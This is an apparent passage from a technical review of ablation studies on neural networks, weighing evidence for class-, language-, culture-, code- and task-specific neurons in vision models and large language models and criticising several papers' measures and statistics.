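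Their work also shows that single ablations can badly underestimate a layer's importance. In one layer of 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network lost its ability to classify pictures, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

### Classes that improve after damage

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a very small network to recognize handwritten digits and removed each of the 20 units in its first hidden layer. The table shows four of the results, in percentage points.

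| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 |
| 19 | −11.6 | 1 loses far more than any other digit |
| 6 | −1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 looks like a unit for the digit 1. With only ten classes, misclassifying most images of one class lowers overall accuracy by about 10 points, so the damage is easier to see in the average than it was with 365 classes.

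The gain for the digit 5 doesn't necessarily mean that unit 3 was interfering with the recognition of 5s. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so accuracy on one digit can rise just because the score for another digit falls. Suppose a picture of a 5 has a score of 4.0 for "5" and 4.2 for "3". If removing a unit lowers the score for "3" by 0.5 on every picture, the network now gets this picture right without having gained any information about 5s, but it will also get some pictures of 3s wrong.

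Accuracy on one class can fall because the network has become less likely to use that label for any picture. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the network wrongly gives that label to other pictures before and after they remove the unit. If removing the bed unit also makes the network less likely to call a hotel room a bedroom, this general shift explains part of the lost accuracy on bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues found that the classes that improved had no obvious connection to the removed unit. This is some evidence against such a shift, which should mostly improve accuracy on similar places.

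Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. After they removed units 4 and 16 together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it could recognize as long as either unit remained. Removing one unit at a time had not revealed most of this dependence. In 20 more networks trained from different starting weights, recognizing some digits generally depended on a few units more than recognizing others did, but the pattern varied between networks. Finding a unit for the digit 1 in one network is therefore poor evidence that another network has one.

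### Whether networks need selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead of removing units afterward. They added a term to the loss that the network minimizes:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of a network for each setting. On CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only about 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

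They also checked whether the networks had just moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. The penalty reduced selectivity in the combinations too, so the low-selectivity networks appear to classify pictures in a different way.

These experiments are strong evidence that networks can learn to work well without selective units. But they don't contradict the results for the bed unit. Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on a unit it already has, and it may rely on that unit even if a network trained differently could work without units of that kind.

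In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why networks develop selective units they don't seem to need. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network.

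Penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start of training clearly reduced the network's final accuracy, but starting the penalty after one to five epochs hardly changed it. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selective units in those layers are largely left over from a brief period when they helped the network learn. In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units from those layers did less damage than removing random ones.

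Units in the last part of the network, by contrast, stayed selective throughout training, and removing the most selective ones reduced accuracy more than removing random units. This makes a class label more believable for a late unit than for an early one. But Ranadive and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so they could have missed an early unit that matters for only one of the 1,000 classes.

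### Separate filters for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues tested two much broader categories, faces and objects. They trained one convolutional network to identify 1,714 people from their faces and to sort objects into 423 categories. They then ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing them reduced performance on each task.

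Removing the top 20% of units for faces mainly damaged face recognition, and removing the top 20% for objects mainly damaged object recognition. This is a double dissociation, even though the network's design did not require it to separate the tasks.

Networks trained only on faces or only on objects were poor at recognizing the other, so the two tasks seem to need different visual information. Dobs and colleagues also found separation for other kinds of picture, but the degree varied, which makes it less likely that training on any two tasks automatically produces the same split.

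Besides using different pictures, the face task requires telling individuals of one kind apart, while the object task mostly requires telling kinds apart. The filters that seem specific to faces could therefore partly be responding to the need for fine distinctions. Testing the same filters on a task such as identifying individual dogs would help separate these explanations.

Choosing the filters by their activity would have given quite different results. In the same network, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four common measures of face selectivity with the ranking from ablation. The measure that best matched the ablation ranking, a face version of the class selectivity index, had an absolute rank correlation with it of only 0.29. By one measure, up to 20% of individual units in a layer were face-selective, compared with at most 3% by the others.

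Activity better predicts the effect of silencing for groups of units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) silenced all of a network's face-selective units and measured the damage to recognition of many categories. Categories that activated those units more strongly generally suffered more, with a correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude. The correlation was similar when they selected the units by a different method or silenced only those in one late layer. This correlation leaves more than half of the variation between categories unexplained.

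### Current vision models

The evidence for class-specific effects is strongest in older convolutional networks. Most recent work studies vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Researchers usually remove groups of components from these models, and the results are mixed.

Some studies show only that the chosen components matter. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing circuits for visual concepts lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.81. Showing that a circuit serves one concept also requires comparing the effect of removing it on pictures with and without that concept.

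*I Walk the Line* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for attention heads that may help a model connect the parts of a continuous outline into one object. The experimenters replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured how well a simple classifier could still tell from the model's activations which parts belonged together. They subtracted the drop in performance on scrambled pictures from the drop on intact ones to get the interaction between picture types. The chosen heads typically had a larger interaction than control heads in at least one layer of each model. This result is suggestive, but a model has many layers, and one may stand out by chance.

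*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) selects 16 heads in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, for each of several picture datasets. It then alters each set of heads and measures accuracy on every dataset. Accuracy fell more on datasets whose own heads overlapped more with the altered set, so heads chosen for one dataset could also matter for related ones. This supports specialization for broad families of pictures more than for single classes.

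*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a result opposite to that for the bed unit. It describes patterns of activity in a vision transformer that correlate with particular classes. In the deeper half of the model, removing the pattern most correlated with a class hurt performance on that class less than on another class chosen at random. The paper suggests that these patterns may suppress the feature they respond to, as some inhibitory neurons do in the brain. The test used only ten pictures per class, so it needs repeating on a larger sample. If the result holds, labeling a component by the class that activates it could be seriously misleading in these models.

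Many studies of current models still don't report results by class. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, removed random parts of three models that locate and name objects in photographs, usually with 100 random selections for each setting. Some removals slightly improved the models' average score for naming objects. That score gives common classes more weight, so a serious loss on a rare class could barely change it, just as the loss on youth hostels barely changed AlexNet's overall accuracy. Hütten and colleagues plan to study individual classes.

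## Claims about language, subject and task neurons in language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but researchers who study language models have to choose their own categories. They have mostly chosen human languages, code, subjects such as law and science, and types of reasoning. Some of their claims are based mainly on measurements of neuron activity, and others on ablations across dozens of tasks.

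### Language neurons chosen by their effect

LAPE chooses language neurons by how often they fire, whereas *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) chooses them by their estimated contribution to the model's output. It works backward from the output, dividing the output score among the neurons that produced it, so that each neuron gets a relevance score for each input. For each language, it calculates the *kurtosis* of each neuron's scores, which is high when a few inputs have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. Neurons with unusually high kurtosis in one language become candidates for that language.

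Le and Li set these neurons to zero in Llama-2-7B and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests in three languages. The intact model scored 45.8% on MMLU (English), 34.7% on C-Eval (Chinese) and 37.2% on Belebele (Vietnamese). The table shows the change in percentage points after zeroing these neurons, and after zeroing the same number of LAPE neurons or random neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
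|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, for English | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 |
| CRANE, for Chinese | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| CRANE, for Vietnamese | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 |
| LAPE, for English | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| LAPE, for Chinese | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| LAPE, for Vietnamese | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Random, same size as English set | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Random, same size as Chinese set | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
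| Random, same size as Vietnamese set | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Removing the LAPE neurons changed accuracy less than removing random neurons did, and the change was about equally small in every language. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can respond to a language without being necessary for it. That is true in general, but the damage may not have shown up in multiple-choice accuracy. Verma and colleagues measured perplexity and found large effects from removing some LAPE neurons.

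The most striking result is in Vietnamese, where accuracy fell from 0.372 to 0.223. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the model lost all its ability on this test. But the same intervention also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points. With Belebele's 900 questions, a rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between the Vietnamese and English losses. The effect is clearly not exclusive to Vietnamese, and Le and Li call it selective but non-exclusive.

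Comparing the effects of different neuron sets on the same language weakens the claim further. Removing the English neurons lowered performance on English by 11.0 points, and removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered it by 10.6, so the two sets are almost equally important for English. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered performance on Chinese less than removing random neurons did.

### A specificity score that rewards general damage

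Le and Li summarize each row with a score called LangSpec-F1. It combines two quantities:

precision = loss on the target language / (loss on the target + largest loss on any other language)

recall = loss on the target language / original score on the target.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the Vietnamese neurons, precision is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58 and recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, which gives a score of 0.47. The corresponding LAPE set scores zero because removing it improved performance on Vietnamese.

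This score is a poor measure of specificity. A set of neurons whose removal reduced performance to zero in every language would score about 0.67 if performance had been equal across languages beforehand. A set whose removal reduced performance in the target language by a tenth and affected no other language would score only 0.18, although its effect would be exclusive to the target. If removing the Vietnamese neurons had reduced performance in English exactly as much as in Vietnamese, they would still have scored 0.44.

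Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered scores by 12.0 points in Vietnamese but only 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese, which is better evidence for a category-specific effect. But they also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the chat model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. By that measure, removing the English neurons harmed the model's Vietnamese more than removing the Vietnamese neurons did, lowering the grade from 7.0 to 3.2 rather than to 4.9.

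The most important missing check is a comparison of the languages on the same task. MMLU and C-Eval test knowledge, while Belebele tests reading comprehension, so the task changes along with the language. Using Belebele for all three languages would remove this problem, because it has the same questions in 122 language variants. Le and Li also report only one random set for each size.

### Sparse features for one language or several

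Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations of the same sentences into ten languages to keep the meaning constant. They ranked each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. They then removed the top two features for each language from two Gemma models and a Llama model by subtracting the part of the residual stream along each feature's direction. This is slightly broader than switching the feature off, because other features can contribute along the same direction.

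Removing a language's features raised the loss on that language much more than the average loss on the others, which supports a category-specific effect. But averaging over the other languages hides an important exception. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing the French features clearly raised the loss on Spanish in some layers, while the loss on Japanese hardly changed. At least one of these "French" features may therefore serve several Romance languages. Testing Italian and Portuguese alongside Spanish would help define the category.

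Single ablations can also mislead. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was close to the sum. The features may therefore partly substitute for each other in French.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether the features respond only to particular words. They wrote Spanish sentences that ended with a French or Korean noun. The Spanish feature responded more strongly to the noun in these sentences than to the noun alone, and the feature for the noun's own language responded less strongly. So these features reflect the surrounding language as well as the word itself. However, the test measured only activity and used just five basic sentences per language. It would also be useful to test romanized text for languages such as Korean, for the reasons given earlier about script.

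### Separating culture from language

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) tried to find neurons that serve a culture but not its language. For each of six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian), Namazifard and Galke ran LAPE on Wikipedia text to find language neurons. They then ran it on proverbs, survey statements, poems, social norms and other cultural material. They called a neuron a "pure" culture neuron if LAPE selected it on the cultural text but not on the Wikipedia text.

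On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure in this sense. Setting these to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as removing all the culture neurons did. The rise was mostly limited to the matching culture, and zeroing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This is reasonable evidence for a category-specific effect, although the random sets were matched only in number, not by layer, and the culture neurons were concentrated in the upper layers.

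The evidence that the neurons serve culture is much weaker. The German material, for example, includes survey statements in German, so it differs from the Persian material in language as well as culture. Subtracting the neurons that LAPE found on Wikipedia doesn't solve this, because LAPE keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A German-language neuron that falls just outside that 1% on Wikipedia but just inside it on proverbs would count as purely cultural. So would a neuron for informal German, since Wikipedia articles contain little of it.

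A better test would include English text about German customs and German text with no particular connection to German culture. A pure culture neuron should matter for the English text but not the German text. Repeating the subtraction with German Wikipedia and German news would also help. If half of the "news neurons" also turned out to be pure, the 56.7% would be weak evidence about culture.

Namazifard and Galke also found no pure culture neurons common to all six cultures, and take this as a sign that the model's cultural representations are highly specific. But the method practically guarantees this result, because a neuron that fires equally often on all six kinds of text has the highest possible entropy, so the search would discard it.

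### A head that matters for code and lies dormant on Wikipedia

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B behaves very differently on GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero substantially raised the model's loss on GitHub but had minimal effect on Wikipedia.

The explanation involves *attention sinks*. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it must attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Many heads then put nearly all their weight on the first token, which typically contributes a vector close to zero. The head's output is then also close to zero, and Guo and colleagues call the head dormant. On Wikipedia text, this head attends almost entirely to the first token, while on code it attends to other positions.

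This makes the claim more credible than the two ablation results alone, because a head whose output is already nearly zero leaves nothing for a backup to replace. The head's activity and the effect of ablating it both support a category-specific effect, possibly an exclusive one.

However, "code" may not be the best name for the category. Guo and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters in which the model had to copy the previous character whenever it reached one of three "trigger" characters. Its attention head was active at the triggers and dormant elsewhere, so its activity depended on individual tokens rather than the type of document. The Llama head could also be responding to something that is common in code and rare in Wikipedia articles. Testing it on legal citations, tables and mathematical formulas would help to check this. Guo and colleagues chose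 the Llama head from the model's 1,024 because its behavior was easy to interpret, so the size of its effect needs to be checked on held-out text and compared with that of other heads in the same layer. An equivalence test on Wikipedia text would show whether the head's minimal effect there is negligible.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, later compared 12 ways of recognizing an inactive head in 14 models. For each input, they measured all the heads, set those that looked inactive to zero at once, and recorded the model's answer on MMLU. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads this way and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

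The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in its layer. Looking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of heads on average, because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens that each contribute little.

Because the experiment removed dormant heads together, these results make it less likely that each one seems unnecessary only because other dormant heads compensate for it. But the set of removed heads changed with every input, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular head serves a particular category. To test that, a researcher could record which heads are dormant on code, prose and mathematics, then remove each set in turn and test the model on new examples of all three. The loss could also have increased slightly without changing accuracy on MMLU.

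### Neurons for facts

Some claims concern neurons for one relation, or kind of fact, such as who runs a company, whatever the company. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in Llama-2 models. Deactivating more of the neurons chosen for a relation made the models fail on more facts of that kind. But some of the neurons also affected other relations, including ones with little obvious connection to the first, and some had effects in other languages too.

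Deactivating one relation's neurons could also improve the models' answers about another, so the effect is not strictly exclusive to one relation. Researchers should therefore report the effect on each of the other relations separately and test whether it changes sign.

### Neurons that predict errors

Earlier research found that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand neurons can predict when a model will *hallucinate*, or confidently state something false. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons that predict hallucination in one subject also do so in others. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and six sets of questions, covering general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and security flaws in code. For each model and subject, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from the activity of a few selected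 neurons, then tested it on all six subjects.

A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.29 in each of the five models, so the classifiers transfer poorly between subjects.

It is less clear that the subject is the reason, because the tasks also differed in format. The general knowledge questions required free-form answers, the law and science questions were multiple choice, the finance task was classifying a sentence's tone, and the last two tasks were yes-or-no decisions. A classifier could learn signs of error that apply only to one format. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both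 subjects involve structured reasoning, but these were also the only two subjects with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Testing all six subjects in one format would separate the two explanations.

The samples were also small, ranging from 26 to 264 answers per test. The smallest was for moral questions in Llama, where the 95% interval for the classifier's score runs from 0.54 to 0.94. A classifier trained on general knowledge scored higher on those moral questions (0.876) than the one trained on moral questions did in the main results (0.805), but with only 26 answers, this difference could easily be chance.

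Poor transfer also doesn't establish that each subject has its own error neurons. The classifiers selected from hundreds of thousands of neurons using relatively few examples. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained them on the same data with another random seed, the selected sets had an average intersection over union of only 0.467. This resembles phantom specialization, where repeated searches on one category give results that differ nearly as much as those from different categories.

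The ablation does not support a causal claim. In three of the models, Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero and asked 200 new questions per subject. The error rate rose by 0.19 percentage points within the neurons' own subject (p = 0.32) and by 0.01 on other subjects. The reported p-value implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5 points for the within-subject change, which would probably pass an equivalence test with a margin of one point. These neurons are therefore selectively active but have little or no effect on the error rate. This also undermines the paper's warning that suppressing the wrong subject's neurons could be counterproductive, because suppressing neurons barely changed the error rate within or outside their subject.

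### A study of 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the most extensive ablation study of task categories. In the human brain, partly separate networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues tested whether neurons in language models are divided in a similar way, using six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

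The 46 tasks include 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each item has two versions with different correct answers. In one language task, the correct verb is "stand" after "the actresses" and "stands" after "the actress". In one physical reasoning task, the model decides whether an object floats or sinks. Han and colleagues kept only items for which a model answered both versions correctly, and only tasks where this happened at least 60% of the time.

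They then estimated every neuron's effect on every task with *attribution patching*:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "the actresses" and 0.5 for "the actress", and the gradient is 0.1, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. This approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the alternative input, without a separate run for each neuron. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

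Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. Clustering the tasks by these overlaps largely recovered the four domains. Although language neurons were also common in early layers, the domains' neurons were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so differences in layer can't explain most of the separation.

### What the ablations found

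For the causal test, Han and colleagues removed the neurons selected for one task and measured accuracy on another. The 46 tasks give 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs. This design ensures that they did not measure the damage on items they had used to choose the neurons.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. The table gives the average loss in accuracy for each domain, in percentage points.

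| Domain | Its neurons, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The language neurons were the most selective, and removing them lowered performance in other domains by less than half a point. The physical reasoning neurons were less selective. Removing them lowered performance in other domains by about a quarter as much as in their own. For social reasoning, the difference was not significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15), but with only nine social tasks, this doesn't rule out a real difference.

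The last column compares different neurons on the same tasks, so it addresses the possibility that some domains are just easier to disrupt. Removing language neurons lowered language scores by 20.4 points, while removing other domains' neurons lowered them by 0.4. For formal reasoning, the drops were 32.0 and 1.9 points. These results form a strong double dissociation, and the pattern of effects was similar across the six models. The evidence for a category-specific effect is therefore very good for language and formal reasoning, fairly good for physical reasoning and suggestive for social reasoning.

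None of the results establishes an exclusive effect. The result for language neurons comes close, but Han and colleagues did not specify in advance how small a loss would count as negligible, and an average loss of half a point across 38 other tasks could include a larger loss on one of them.

### How much depends on the ablation

In the main tests, Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its value on the other version of the item. This preserves whatever information the two versions share, but it can also push the model toward the wrong answer, because the versions have different answers. To check that their results didn't depend on this method, they repeated the tests with mean and zero ablation on Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the loss within the neurons' domain, followed by the loss in other domains, in percentage points.

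| Domain | Alternative input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The direction is the same in every case, so the separation doesn't depend on one kind of ablation. But the losses within a domain are two to eight times smaller when activations are replaced with means or zeros, so much of the 25.9% seems to come from inserting misleading values. For most purposes, including editing, the smaller figures are a better guide to how much the model's performance depends on these neurons.

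The result also depends on how many neurons are removed. Removing the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% in the same model raised the loss from 18.3 to 43.0 points within a domain, and from 2.0 to 16.6 points across domains. The claim that domains have separate neurons therefore applies mainly to the top 0.1%. Many of the less important neurons evidently serve several domains.

### Controls for meaning and ability

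Tasks in the same domain also use similar vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. To test whether this explains the overlaps in neurons, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks using four measures of prompt similarity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, the groups based on neurons scored 0.78 and the best groups based on prompts scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

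That advantage was much smaller after controlling for the best of the four measures, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. The standardized effect of belonging to the same domain was then 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Meaning therefore probably accounts for part of the overlap, and a richer measure might account for more.

The answers may also be a confounder, because these controls compared only the prompts. Attribution patching was applied at the last position before the answer, so it could favor neurons that help produce a certain type of word. The answer is a number in many formal tasks and an emotion in several social ones. The arithmetic tasks help control for this, since some use digits and others spell the numbers out. A more direct test would use the same two answers, such as "yes" and "no", in every domain.

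Han and colleagues also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2. The model answered both versions correctly for 77% of language items but only 3% to 9% of items in the three reasoning domains. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 (p = 0.05). They conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks.

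This result shows that the prompts and the method don't automatically produce four clear groups. But GPT-2 differs from the large models in much more than its ability to solve these tasks. For example, it represents meaning less well. A better test of their explanation would compare saved copies of one large model from before and after it learned each task.

### How many independent results there are

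The 2,070 pairs are far from independent, because each task appears in 90 of them. Han and colleagues correctly accounted for this in their main test by shuffling the domain labels among the 46 tasks, not among the pairs, and still got a p-value below 0.0001. But they calculated the error bars in their chart of the ablation results as if the pairs were independent, so the bars are probably too narrow.

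Even 46 is too high a count of independent tasks. Two of the arithmetic tasks use the same kind of addition and subtraction, one in digits and the other in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Such tasks, like prompts from one template, are not independent, so a stricter permutation test would move each family of similar tasks as a unit.

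The average also depends on how many tasks each domain has. Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain and has the largest losses. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 to about 19 points, while the loss across domains stays near 2.4. The contrast is still large, but an average that excluded pairs of nearly identical tasks and covered only pairs such as arithmetic and code would be more informative. The overlap results give some reason to expect that the contrast would remain, since mathematics shared more neurons with code than with physical reasoning.

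### An earlier search for a language network

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for brain-like specialization in language models. They used a *localizer*, a method from brain imaging that compares responses to ordinary sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They called the units with the largest difference the language network. Across 18 models, removing these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while removing random units did not.

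With the same approach, some models seemed to have specialized units for reasoning or social understanding, but the models differed considerably. The selection method may explain much of the contrast with Han and colleagues' results. A localizer selects units by their activity, whereas attribution patching selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Han and colleagues also excluded tasks that a model couldn't do reliably. Applying both methods to the same models and tasks would show which of these differences matters.
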